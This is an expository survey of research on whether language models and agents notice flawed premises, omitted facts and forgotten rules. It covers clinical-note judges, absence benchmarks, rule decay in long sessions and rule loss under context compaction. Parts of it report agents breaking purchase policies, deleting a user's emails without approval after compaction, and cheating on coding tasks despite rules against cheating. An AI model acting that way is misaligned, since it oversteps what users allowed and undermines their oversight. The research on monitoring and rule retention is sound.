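Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so readers can see some problems that the models notice but leave out of their answers. In one problem from Li and colleagues' 2025 study, a girl knits with a quarter of a 364-yard skein of yarn, but the amount she used is also given as 182 yards, which is half. DeepSeek-R1 found the contradiction, went back over it several times, and decided to ignore the fraction. Its answer gave a total of 364 yards and didn't mention the conflict.

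Output lengths suggest that this was not a rare case. On the easier problems, DeepSeek-R1 wrote an average of 956 tokens for a sound problem and 2,590 for a flawed one. When prompted to check the premises, it wrote only 1,014 for a flawed one. o4-mini's output also more than doubled on flawed problems, from 331 tokens to 782, although it reported so few flaws. In the loose sense of "detect" used so far, the models often detected that something was different. But a contradiction can also make a problem slower to solve without the model recognising it.

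In *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured noticing more directly. They removed one necessary number from each of 582 school mathematics problems and used GPT-4o to check the models' reasoning for doubts that the problems could be solved.

| Model | Doubts the problem in its reasoning | Declines to answer or asks for the number | Doubts it but answers anyway, at least |
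|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 16.5% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-32B trained on R1's reasoning | 83.3% | 24.6% | 59% |
| s1.1-32B | 100% | 16.0% | 84% |

The last column is the first column minus the second, which gives the smallest share consistent with both. Doubt appeared early, between the second and fourth step on average. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before answering, declined 47% of these problems, more than any of the three models.

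These rates probably overstate how often the models recognised the gap. Fan and colleagues don't report how often the models voiced doubts about complete problems, and a model that routinely expresses doubt about whether a problem makes sense would score near 100%. Huang and colleagues used a stricter criterion, which required the reasoning to recognise a need to ask the user. Among responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 that failed to ask about a missing premise, 19% to 28% met this criterion. When the researchers deleted the question and left only the premises, at most 5% of the failures met it. In over 90% of those failures, the models made up a question and answered it.

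A model's written reasoning can leave out information the model has about an error. Goel and colleagues' probes separated reasoning with planted errors from clean reasoning almost perfectly (AUC above 0.98). Yet the four non-reasoning models tested expressed no uncertainty in any of their outputs (258 per model), and the reasoning models did so in 1% to 2% of theirs. The same probes were close to chance at predicting which attempts would fail, so the information they detected about the error did not indicate what the model would do about it.

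### Gaps and usable falsehoods

Whether a model objects to a flaw also depends on whether the flaw stops it from finishing the task. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, added an unsupported premise to school mathematics problems. Two versions of one question asked for a total in dollars. One added the premise that Jones was born in Ohio, and the other that Jones sells each item for $3. The original problem mentions neither fact, but only the price allows a calculation. A model given the birthplace replied that the problem contains no financial information, but when given the price, it multiplied 14 by $3 and answered $42.

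Four models with up to 26 billion parameters objected to the usable premises 8 to 30 points less often than to the useless ones. Madiraju concedes that this may be reasonable, since a user who says "given that" may be asking the model to assume a price. Failing to object is harder to justify when an agent gets the price from a tool result or a retrieved document.

Another of Madiraju's experiments replaced a correct number partway through a worked solution with a wrong one. The model could check the number against the problem, so missing the error is harder to excuse here. The smallest Gemma model flagged only 34% of these errors. When the changed number came early in the solution, the model reached the correct answer 19% of the time, compared with 42% when the number was deleted. When it came late, the figures were 35% and 98%.

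*Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) seems to find the opposite, because the models it tested handled explicit conflicts between constraints far better than missing information. The results are consistent if models report problems mainly when they can't continue or when the input openly contradicts itself. An agent can't calculate a total without a price, but it can fill a gap in a plan with an assumption and continue. Plausible falsehoods neither block the task nor look wrong, and in *From Passive Response to Proactive Correction* (2026) small models were worse at detecting them than contradictions, even when the prompt warned of possible errors. If this explanation is right, the unapproved $180 refund would be hard to notice, since nothing prevents the agent from paying it.

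When Madiraju instructed the smallest Gemma model to label each question as one to answer, query or reject before responding, it performed worse. Its accuracy on sound questions fell from 61% to 39%, and the share of contradictory questions it correctly rejected fell from 30% to 5%.

The models' preference for usable falsehoods did not carry over to judging solutions. Madiraju altered worked solutions by either adding an invented supporting fact or deleting a required step, then asked the same models whether the answer followed. The largest model rejected 29% of the solutions with an invented fact, 5% of those with a deleted step and 2% of the intact ones. Its J, the rejection rate for altered solutions minus the rate for intact ones, was therefore 0.27 for invented facts and 0.03 for deleted steps. However, accepting a solution with a deleted step is defensible when the reader can infer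 that step.

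## Noticing that something is missing

The $180 refund breaks the shop's policy because the record doesn't include a manager's approval. A reader can sometimes infer a deleted step, but not an approval. A model can find a wrong amount by reading the line that contains it. To notice a missing approval, the model has to know that the policy requires one, search everything that could contain it, and find nothing.

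Attention is poorly suited to finding what is missing, because a missing item has no token to attend to. If a refund has no approval, an attention head that matches refunds to approvals still has to put its attention somewhere, perhaps on the approval of a different refund. This should make a missing item harder to detect than an error in the text, though not impossible, since a model could learn to recognize when a search has found no match.

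### Deleted lines

The simplest test gives the model a text and a copy with some lines deleted, and asks it to list the deleted lines. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models this way, deleting about 10% of the lines from poems, number sequences and code changes from GitHub. Inputs averaged only 5,000 tokens, and a short program could solve every case by comparing the two versions. The best model overall, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, had an F1 score of 87% on poems, 95% on number sequences and 31% on code changes. GPT-4o scored 38%, 48% and 39%.

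Three of the models also took a version of the test with inserted lines instead of deleted ones. They scored about 99% on poems, compared with an average of 45.5% for deletions, and at least 86% on code changes, compared with 32%. Part of this difference is probably due to style rather than absence. The inserted lines came from *Harry Potter*, so they stood out from the poems and the code, whereas the deleted lines matched the style of their surroundings. Inserting lines from a similar poem would have been a fairer comparison.

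Scores were also lower when fewer lines were missing. Fu and colleagues suggest that a model can copy out several consecutive missing lines together, while scattered gaps interrupt it. The scoring may also contribute, because F1 can fall when fewer lines are missing even if the model's catch rate and false alarm rate stay the same. If a model lists 80% of the deleted lines and wrongly lists 5% of the remaining ones, its F1 on a 100-line poem is 0.86 when 50 lines are missing and 0.58 when only 5 are. A long log with a single missing approval is an extreme case of having few lines missing.

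To test the attention explanation, the researchers put the marker "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. Average scores rose from 67% to 83% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 36% to 52% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 40% to 62% for Llama-4-Maverick. This fits the idea that models need something to attend to. However, the markers also reveal the number and location of the gaps, which would help under almost any explanation. Even with every gap marked, the best of the three models scored only 65% on code changes, so finding the gap can't be the only difficulty there.

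These scores are from 2025, and two of the three tasks are now close to solved. In *Croissant Tasks*, a study on reproducing research, Benjelloun, Bianco and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent rebuild the benchmark and ran it with Claude 4 Sonnet, a 2025 model. The model scored about 99% on poems and 100% on number sequences. On code changes, it scored 45% with prompts taken from the original paper and 23% with prompts written from a structured description of the task. This gap suggests that the code scores depend partly on how the model understands the instructions. In mid-2026, the leaderboard for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* still had the original paper's models at the top, so this section has no scores for the current generation of models.

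### Facts left out of clinical notes

Reviewers rarely have a complete copy to compare against. AI scribes, for example, draft clinical notes from medical consultations. In three published audits, omissions made up 54% to 86% of the errors in such notes. A common safeguard is a second model, called a judge, that reads the transcript and the note and flags problems. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges notice omissions.

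The researchers needed notes with exactly one known gap. They could not use clinicians' notes as the complete version, because all 98 they audited differed materially from the corresponding transcripts. Instead, they had models list the facts in each transcript, repaired the note to match the list, and removed one fact. Clinical notes repeat information, so removing every trace of a fact was difficult. Of 126 attempts, 55 failed verification, mostly because the fact remained in some form or the note no longer read naturally.

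The final test set has 293 notes with an omission. The omitted fact is completely missing from 150 of them, a fragment remains in 86, and a full restatement appears elsewhere in the other 57. For comparison, there are 202 notes with added or altered content and 112 clean ones.

Eight versions of a judge that reads the whole note scored each flawed note and its clean version separately. When the flaw was added or altered content, they scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs, counting ties as half. When the flaw was an omission, they did so in 50% to 63% of pairs, where 50% is chance.

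A deployed judge gets one note at a time, without its paired version. The table compares three of the whole-note judges with two methods that first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note.

| Method | Catch rate | False alarm rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole note, is it accurate? (yes/no) | 9.6% | 8.9% | 0.01 |
| Whole note, is it accurate and complete? (yes/no, eight calls) | 42.3% | 32.1% | 0.10 |
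| Whole note, accurate and complete (score, eight calls) | 8.3% | 6.5% | 0.02 |
| Fact-by-fact pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% | 0.22 |
| One prompt that lists facts, then checks them | 36.9% | 6.2% | 0.31 |

The three whole-note judges passed 90%, 58% and 92% of the notes with an omission. The second judge caught more omissions only by also flagging about a third of the clean notes. All eight versions had an AUC between 0.50 and 0.58, so no threshold would have made them useful.

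Most of the fixes that Fox and colleagues tried changed how readily the judge flagged a note, so catches and false alarms moved together. When they asked the single-call yes/no judge about completeness as well as accuracy, its catch rate rose from 10% to 40% and its false alarm rate from 9% to 32%. A partial exception was telling a different judge explicitly to report omissions, which raised its catch rate from 13% to 26% and left its false alarm rate at 12%. The choice of model matters too. A Gemini judge, given the completeness prompt with scores, caught about 20% of omissions with false alarms on 1% to 4% of clean notes.

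*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found a similar threshold effect outside medicine. It asked models to review lists of acceptable answers, some of which had members missing. The models proposed about 1.1 additions per list even when nothing was missing, but recovered only 10% to 15% of the missing members. More capable models were more willing to add something, but no better at finding what was missing. A frontier model had a much higher raw detection rate than the smaller models, but it also proposed the same additions for complete lists. Its detection rate was no higher than its false alarm rate on one type of list, and lower on the other.

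### What a fact-by-fact check recovers

The pipeline in the table replaces the open question "is anything missing?" with a check for each specific fact. One model lists the medically important facts in the transcript without seeing the note. A second step removes weak or duplicate facts, leaving about 38, and grades those by severity. The judge then checks whether the note contains each fact, and the pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is absent. This gives the judge something definite to look for, much as naming the wanted identifier did for the models in the retrieval tests by Liu and colleagues.

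Both the list of facts and the separate verdicts help. In a test on 131 of the omissions, a judge scoring the whole note ranked 57% of pairs correctly. Adding the list to its prompt raised this to 63%, and having it give a verdict on each fact from a similar list raised it to 79%. Letting the original judge reason at length before scoring raised accuracy from 57% to 67%, a smaller gain than the separate verdicts gave.

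If the pipeline averages the verdicts, it dilutes the evidence again, because one missing fact among 38 barely changes the average. Clean notes contained 95.3% of their facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%. At a false alarm rate of about 2%, a threshold on the average caught 8% of the omissions in the same test, while the rule about critical facts caught 21% using the same verdicts.

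The best method still missed most omissions. Some of the misses are debatable, because a note that states the fact under another heading is arguably not deficient. The pipeline flagged none of those 57 notes and the single prompt flagged four. Excluding those notes, the catch rates would be about 31% and 44%. Fox and colleagues count these misses as real failures because in 90% of such notes the surviving statement is in a different section, where a later reader may not look.

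The benchmark may also favour methods that work from lists, since the researchers created the omissions by deleting items from a list of facts. Fox and colleagues respond that a simple fact-checking method with its own prompts ranked pairs as well as the pipeline did. That method also works from a list, though, so its result rules out an advantage from shared wording but not from shared structure.

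A better test used 261 real notes from commercial scribes, 87 of them with a verified omission. The single prompt caught 85% of omissions but raised false alarms on 44% of the other notes. After the researchers reset its threshold on these notes, it caught 32% with 5% false alarms. The best whole-note judge, at its original threshold, caught 30% with 10% false alarms. The single prompt's advantage in J, 0.27 versus 0.20, was much smaller than on the constructed notes. Real notes often leave out several facts at once, which probably makes the omissions easier to catch for a judge that forms an overall impression.

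The study makes two comparisons with physicians, and neither is head-to-head. In the first, a physician who co-wrote the study reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best whole-note judge disagreed, without knowing which method had produced which judgment. The physician sided with the pipeline all ten times. Because the notes were selected for disagreement, this doesn't show how often either method is right overall. The physician agreed less often with the pipeline's severity grades. Of ten facts the pipeline had rated critical, the physician agreed on one when grading blind and on six after seeing more context, although all ten were clinically material.

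The second comparison comes from an earlier experiment in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. They caught between a quarter and a third of both the planted omissions and the planted factual errors. Like the judges, they missed most omissions, but they did not miss omissions more often than errors. Their catch rates are not comparable with the judges' because the material was different and the physicians had no transcript to check against.

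### Does a longer record make absence harder to notice?

A longer record has more places where the missing thing could be. In AbsenceBench, length accounted for about 55% of the variation in scores on poems, averaged over three models, but only 19% on number sequences and 8% on code changes. Two studies of patient records test the effect of length more directly, because models answer the same questions given different amounts of the record. These records are long enough that a model has to search them to find that a fact is missing, unlike the mathematics problems with missing premises.

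In *ClinTraceBench*, Wang, Zhao and Zhao (2026) turned the hospital records of 385 patients into dialogues covering several visits. They asked four models 1,500 questions about test results and drugs that the dialogues never mention. The right answer is that the information is insufficient. The models gave that answer 92% of the time when they saw only the last visit, and 76% when they saw the full record. All four did worse with the full record. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, which missed some long-winded refusals. More lenient scoring gives 93% and 84%.

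Models might refuse more often when the record is short, whatever the question. The benchmark has 1,500 questions about test results that are in the full record, and these allow a partial check. The table shows averages over the four models.

| What the model saw | Unanswerable: says information is insufficient | Answerable: gives the right test result |
|---|---|---|
| Last visit only | 92% | 14% |
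| Five visits retrieved for the question | 80% | 78% |
| Full record | 76% | 81% |

Models that saw only the last visit could rarely answer either kind of question, presumably because most of the results came from earlier visits. Saying that the information was insufficient was then usually correct for both kinds, so models didn't need to tell them apart. The middle row is more informative because a search system had shortened the record but kept most of the relevant evidence. With this shorter record, models did about 3 points better on unanswerable questions and 3 points worse on answerable ones than with the full record. ClinTraceBench is therefore weak evidence that length itself makes models overlook missing information.

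The second study provides stronger evidence. *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?* (Akinrele, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on 1,000 questions about patient histories averaging 35,000 tokens. Of the questions, 286 asked for a conclusion that the history doesn't support. The models saw either the full history or one of four selections from it, each about 7,000 tokens long. On the 286 unsupported questions, average accuracy was lowest with the full history (14.8%) and highest with "semantic" retrieval (33.5%), which supplies short extracted facts relevant to the question.

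Those averages overstate the difference. With the full history, Mistral-7B failed to produce a valid answer to 821 of the 1,000 questions, and the researchers counted every failure as wrong. Without Mistral, the averages are 14.0% and 23.9%. Qwen3-8B's context window was too small for many of the histories, so the histories it received were often cut short. LLaMA-3.2-3B and GLM-4-9B could read every history in full, so their averages give the cleanest comparison.

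| What the model saw | Unanswerable, correct | Answerable, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 13% | 58% |
| Most recent visits | 27% | 40% |
| Retrieved facts ("semantic") | 27% | 45% |
| Retrieved passages ("episodic") | 25% | 58% |
| Retrieved facts and passages ("hybrid") | 28% | 60% |

The results with the most recent visits and with the retrieved facts fit the rival explanation, because the models did better on unanswerable questions and worse on answerable ones. The results with the retrieved passages don't fit it, because the two models rejected about twice as many unsupported questions as with the full history and still answered just as many of the others correctly. A short record also doesn't always lead to more refusals. Qwen rejected 9% of the unsupported questions when it saw the most recent visits, compared with 17% when it saw the full history.

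Removing irrelevant history seems to help these small models tell which questions the record can answer. Akinrele and colleagues don't report how often the models wrongly refused answerable questions, so J can't be calculated. Retrieval also both shortens the record and gathers the passages most likely to settle the question. If the supporting fact isn't in those passages, its absence may be easier to notice. The researchers used another model to judge the answers, and it agreed with a second judge 79% of the time, but that noise is unlikely to explain a doubling.

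### A partial search that looks complete

An agent usually has to fetch its own evidence, so it can report that something is absent when it hasn't finished looking. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) describes an agent that had to find every product in an online shop that met certain criteria and save the list to a file. The shop had more than 200 products, and the agent's tool returned 100 at a time. None of the first 100 qualified, so the agent concluded that no product did and left the file empty without requesting the next page.

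Zeng and colleagues think the long tool output led the agent to treat one page as the whole catalogue. They observed such failures as contexts grew and say these were rare in short contexts, but they give no frequencies. An agent could also fail to request the next page when its context is short, but this wouldn't show in a small shop whose catalogue fits on one page.

The benchmark's overall results are consistent with agents searching too little. It has 15 kinds of task, each with the same instructions but between 8,000 and 256,000 tokens of material to explore. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 96% of tasks at the smallest size and 15% at the largest, and GPT-5.2 went from 72% to 21%. For most models, the number of tool calls stopped growing at about 96,000 tokens, even though there was more to read at larger sizes. More material also requires more work and can exceed a model's context window,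 as the largest size did for Claude, so these declines don't isolate the effect of a long history.

All four models tested with 128,000 tokens of material did better when the agents could write code that calls the tools. GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 39% to 49%, and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 11% to 24%. A loop in the code can request every page until none remain, so the agent no longer has to judge whether it has seen the whole catalogue. The code also keeps most of the tool output out of the agent's context, which may account for some of the gain.

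## Rules stated early in a long session

In a long session, the rule that makes the $180 refund a breach may have appeared only once, two hundred steps before the refund. The rule may still be in the context but have less influence on what the agent does, or it may be gone because the software running the agent replaced the early history with a summary. Without the rule, an approved refund and an unapproved one look equally acceptable.

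Studies of these two problems mostly measure whether agents break rules, not whether they notice a breach, so the evidence about noticing is indirect.

### Rules that are still in the context

Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, tested 12 models on a simulated debugging task in 4,416 trials. In the second turn, the model read a policy file with eight formatting rules, of which three required something in every response and five prohibited something. At turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25, the model received a request for a detailed incident report, and a program checked the report against the rules. Some sessions had no added text, and others included descriptions of 20 cloud tools, about 10,000 tokens in all. For two models, a third set of sessions used neutral tool descriptions of similar length instead.

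Mistral Large 3 showed the clearest decline. The table gives the share of its reports that followed each rule in the plain sessions, with 30 trials per turn.

| Rule | Turn 5 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bullet points | 73% | 33% | 20% |
| No code blocks | 100% | 77% | 53% |
| No headers | 100% | 93% | 87% |
| No first person | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Never write "however" | 100% | 97% | 100% |
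| Include the incident number | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Begin with a status label | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| End with an audit tag | 100% | 93% | 100% |

Models kept including the required elements but stopped following the ban on bullet points, which is the contrast in the paper's title. But compliance fell much for only two of the five prohibitions, so the pattern doesn't apply to prohibitions in general.

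Gamage reports results for each rule from three other models. Qwen 3.5's compliance with the bullet-point rule fell from 60% to 10%, but it also left out the required audit tag in more than half of its reports at every depth. Nemotron followed the required rules more often later in the session than at turn 5. Gemma 4 31B had no breaches in 178 plain sessions and two in 185 sessions with the cloud tools, and Gamage could not establish why it had so few. Between turn 5 and turn 25, the share of plain-session reports that broke at least one rule rose in seven of the 12 models, fell in three and stayed the same in two.

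A prohibition may look more fragile than a requirement partly because a single slip breaks it. The incident number has to appear only once, but a bullet point could appear on any line of a 40-line report. If each line had a 2% chance of starting with one, 55% of reports would break the rule. Gamage did not adjust for report length. The model's earlier replies could also matter, since it may repeat their use of the incident number or bullet points.

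Gamage attributes the decline mainly to dilution, but Mistral's results fit that explanation only in part. Adding the cloud tools lowered compliance with the bullet-point rule from 73% to 50% at turn 5. But at turn 16 compliance was higher with the tools (43%) than without them (33%), and at turn 25 it was 20% either way. The neutral descriptions were somewhat longer than the cloud tools but did much less harm, accounting for 38% of the extra rule-breaking in Gemini 2.5 Flash and none of it in Llama 3.3 70B. The subject of the added text mattered more than its length, at least in those two models. Neither model is among the four with results for each rule, so this control can't explain Mistral's decline.

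Formatting rules are also an uncertain proxy for safety rules. Gamage chose them because a program can check them and safety training doesn't reinforce them. Training discourages a model from revealing a password much more strongly than from using bullet points, so the rates probably don't apply to passwords. The rates may be more relevant to a shop's refund limit, which is also an arbitrary rule that the model has no reason to follow unless someone states it.

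There is more direct evidence that the influence of early text fades. In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, Xiang (2026) gave models two different prompts, each followed by the same text, and measured how much the models' internal states still differed. In trained models, the difference shrank by roughly a third each time the text doubled in length, even though each prompt was still in the context. Increasing the attention on an instruction made small models follow it more often, but also made them repeat it in their replies. In conversations with several turns, the improvement in following the instruction was only a trend.

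### Do longer sessions always weaken the rules?

Some 2026 studies find little or no decline. In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) stated one lasting rule at the start of a conversation and tested seven models after 3 to 12 turns. On average, 90.9% of answers satisfied both the rule and the user's request at turn 3, and 90.0% did at turn 12. Gemini 3.1 Pro did much worse than the rest, at 62% overall. Zhu and Yuan also tested the other six models on numerical, format and logical rules. Compliance was 94% at turn 12, 96% at turn 30 and 90% at turn 50.

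When a model failed to follow a rule, Zhu and Yuan asked it to state the rule in a copy of the conversation, and it could in 70 of 79 cases. This shows only that the model could find the rule when asked for it. Some failures had little to do with memory. At turn 50, models could always state the numerical rules but followed them only 79% of the time, and all of these failures involved counting something in the model's own reply.

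What the user asks for may matter more than the number of turns. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) had seven models develop research proposals over six turns under fixed constraints, such as a budget. When the user only wrote "Continue", adherence fell by at most about 0.1 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Requests such as "Make it more novel" lowered it by about another 0.3 points, even though the models could still restate the constraints almost perfectly. Gamage's final request may have had a similar effect, since a detailed incident report is easy to write as bullet points.

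Coding agents can follow a rule less often as a session goes on. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) ran 1,650 sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with a configuration file that told it to start every function with a particular comment. On average, the odds of compliance fell by 5.6% with each additional function. The decline was steepest when the agent built an analytics dashboard. In that task's component files, 98% of the first three functions had the comment, compared with 14% of those from the sixteenth onwards. Compliance did not decline overall when the agent added a login system. McMillan noticed this pattern during the analysis and had not planned to test for it. Neither the rule's position in the file nor the file's length, which ranged from 25 to 500 lines, had a detectable effect on compliance.

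Customer service is closest to the refund example, but the evidence there is less specific. In *SAGE* (2026), a benchmark that scores service agents on following a company's procedures, scores tended to peak at turn 5 and fall by turn 15. In one scenario, the overall score dropped from about 63 to 57 late in the conversation. These scores also include factors such as conversation quality, so they don't show how often agents broke a rule.

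### Rules lost when the history is summarised

Long sessions can outgrow a model's context window. Agent software usually handles this with compaction, in which a model summarises the session so far and the agent continues from the summary instead of the full history. The summary is meant to preserve what the agent needs to finish the task, and a standing rule may not seem necessary for that.

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, compared the same sessions with and without compaction. Each session stated a policy early on, continued with unrelated work, and ended with a request that the agent could fulfil only by breaking the policy. With the full history in context, none of the seven models broke it. After one compaction, they broke it in 30% of sessions, with rates of 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 and 0% for GLM-5.1. The overall rate was 47% when no policy had been stated, so compaction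 removed nearly two-thirds of the policy's effect.

Breaches rose much more for an organisation's own rules than for norms that models tend to follow anyway. The average rise was 50 points for five organisational rules, including 43 points for a $100 limit on purchases, but only 6 points for four general norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. This difference is unsurprising, because losing the policy has little effect on a model that would refuse without being told. A test using only obviously harmful requests would therefore miss most of the problem.

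Chen's follow-up tests suggest that the missing rule caused the violations, rather than the length of the session. GLM-5.1 never broke the policy when given an uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens. It broke the policy 60% of the time when given a summary that left the policy out, and never when Chen put the policy back into the same summary. GLM-5.1 also broke the policy more often when it worked from DeepSeek's summaries (53% of sessions) than from its own (7%), although there were only 15 sessions for each pairing.

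The 30% figure depends on the length of the summaries, which Chen deliberately kept short. As the word limit rose from 15 to 300, the share of summaries that kept the policy went from 23% to 88%, and breaches fell from 28% to 7%. Repeated compaction increased breaches, which reached 78% after four rounds.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, found the same rate of breaches in a longer and more realistic task. They asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails to delete, but not to act until told. It deleted nothing before compaction, which happened at 100,000 tokens. After compaction, when the user said something like "continue", it deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions. The summary omitted the rule in 75 sessions, including 28 of the 30 with deletions. The user prompted the agent to continue only after compaction, so the before-and-after comparison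 is less controlled than Chen's.

Wang and colleagues also inserted rules into contexts of about 100,000 tokens and found that summarising methods kept only 17% of the rules on average. This result probably overstates the usual loss, because they built the chat contexts by joining about 128 separate conversations, and a summariser could reasonably treat an instruction from the first one as out of date. But the summaries also lost most of the rules in research sessions that were not joined this way, and no method kept more than 29% of the constraints that occurred naturally in coding sessions.

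*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined real coding sessions, where much more survived. The next summary kept 81% of 269 constraints that users had stated. It lost 6% of the requirements about what to build, compared with 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. Instructions about how to work are often requirements, so the difference here is not between requirements and prohibitions. Salle and colleagues suggest that summaries keep what the agent needs to continue, and that the agent can recover many product requirements from its own files.

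In a separate test, frontier coding agents worked on a task with three rules against cheating. On average, their first summary left out about one of the three rules and their tenth left out about two, even though the summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.5 rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.7. The missing rules don't explain why agents cheated, because the cheating began before the first summary. An agent that is already cheating may be less likely to include the rules in its summary.

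### Restating and pinning the rules

The obvious remedy for a rule that has faded or disappeared is to restate it. Gamage recommends doing this before compliance falls below half, which means at least every 7 turns for Qwen 3.5 and every 10 for Mistral Large 3. Gamage says this restores compliance, but none of the paper's three arms restated the rules, so the paper did not measure the effect.

When Zhu and Yuan restated the rule after a failure, models fully recovered in about 62% of 79 cases. Some of these recoveries may be due to chance, since the test included only answers that had failed. In Kruthof's study, having models reflect on the brief partway through reduced violations in some models but not in others. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) compared two kinds of reminder for models playing a character. Repeating the full description worked slightly better than asking the model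 to recall it, but this finding is tentative and may not apply to rules, since the study tested personas.

Restating a rule after compaction helps, but may not undo all the harm. In the inbox test, repeating the rule in the user's first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions from 30 to 13 in 100. The summary was the same in both conditions, and in at least one session it described the task as carrying out deletions rather than suggesting them.

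Chen's pinning method keeps the policy out of the summary and adds it back word for word after every compaction. This reduced breaches from 30% to 0% across the seven models and took about 47 tokens. It also worked when the relevant policy was one of 16 pinned rules. Chen also tested permitted requests, such as a purchase below the limit, on three models to check that the agents weren't just refusing everything. With pinning, the agents completed 99% of these requests, compared with 90% when the policy was in an uncompacted history. Rules in the system message, where developers put standing instructions, needed no pinning in Chen's tests because compaction left that message intact. The same rules were vulnerable when they came from a user, a memory entry or a tool result.

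Pinning rules requires identifying them first. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and copy any lasting rule into a separate list, which they attached to the summary. The list captured 90% to 95% of the inserted rules. On questions with two possible answers, compliance rose from about 54%, close to chance, to between 93% and 96%.

A separate list can also keep an old rule in force after the rule has changed. When users changed a rule partway through a conversation but the list still had the old version, the models in Zhu and Yuan's study enforced the old rule in 74% of cases. Updating the list reduced this to zero. If the shop raised its approval limit to $200 during a session, an agent with an outdated list would probably keep stopping $180 refunds that no longer needed approval.

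## Checking one's own work in the session that produced it

A long session also contains the agent's own earlier work. Suppose the support agent paid the $180 refund after writing that the customer qualified for it. If the agent then has to check the session for mistakes, it will read its own argument for the refund along with the record of the payment.

A model could be worse at checking its work in the session that produced it than a fresh copy of the same model would be, because the session is long, the text is the model's own, and the earlier reasoning supports the model's decision. An experiment can isolate each cause by changing it and holding the other two fixed.

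| Possible cause | What to change | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Length | The amount of neutral text before the check | The work and its apparent author |
| Own text | Whether the work appears in the model's turn or the user's | The wording of the work |
| Argument for the answer | Whether the earlier text argues for a wrong answer | Its length and apparent author |

### Same-session and fresh-session review

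A fresh session removes all three. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 produce 30 pieces of work (Python functions, tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. The same model then reviewed each piece three times under each of four conditions, for 360 reviews in total.

| Review | Catch rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, finished work only | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
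| Same session, one review | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session, work and original request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

The fresh review scored significantly higher than a second review in the same session (p = 0.004), so a second look alone does not explain its score. But it did not score significantly higher than a single review in the same session (p = 0.26). A fresh reviewer that also saw the user's original request scored lower than one that saw only the work, though this difference was not quite significant (p = 0.057).

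The first version of the paper reported a clear advantage over a single same-session review, based on the first run (F1 of 37.2% against 25.7%). In the second run, the same-session review scored higher. Song later excluded the third same-session run because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. Including that run would make the advantage significant.

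Even with the controls, the same-session reviews were in Korean and the fresh ones in English, which could have affected both the reviews and the automatic scoring. The errors were planted, so the model had probably never argued for them earlier in the session. Every piece of work contained errors, so there is no false alarm rate.

Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, found clearer support for a fresh context. They seeded 46 faults in three software services and compared tests written by the agent that built each service with tests written by a verifier in a fresh context. The verifier's tests detected more of the faults (p = 0.006), although a few of its tests checked for the wrong behaviour. But the verifier's only job was testing, which may explain part of its advantage.

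Using another company's model as the verifier did not increase detection. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), a follow-up to the Korean study, found that one fresh review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together caught 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two fresh reviews by Claude. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain over Claude alone could come from GPT-5.4 being a stronger reviewer rather than from combining different models.

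### How much is due to length?

An unrelated earlier exchange can reduce checking. Rodionov and colleagues gave models a mathematics problem after an unrelated one in the same chat. Qwen3-32B's reasoning was 5.5% shorter up to its first candidate answer and 21% shorter after it. On olympiad problems, the same setup lowered Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy from 74.5% to 67.0% but hardly affected Gemini 3 Flash.

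Length doesn't explain all the harm, though. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, replayed 264 conversations in which a user revealed a task bit by bit, replacing each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged". This raised the final score by 6.9 points out of 100. When they repeated the word to match the length of each original reply, the score still rose by 6.8 points, so the benefit came from removing the content, not from shortening the history. These scores measure success on the task, not whether the model noticed an error.

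### The same error in the model's own reply

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested ownership by placing the same wrong answer either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, then letting the model continue. An item might state that 1 + 1 is 3. The measure compares how often the model reaches the right answer in each case:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in its own reply ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

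A score of 0 means the error's location makes no difference, and a score of 1 means the model recovers only from the user's errors. Fourteen open models that don't reason before answering averaged 0.645. For reasoning models, the blind spot was small or negative. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.97 on school mathematics, while a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored 0.13. That version still scored 0.49 on trivial questions.

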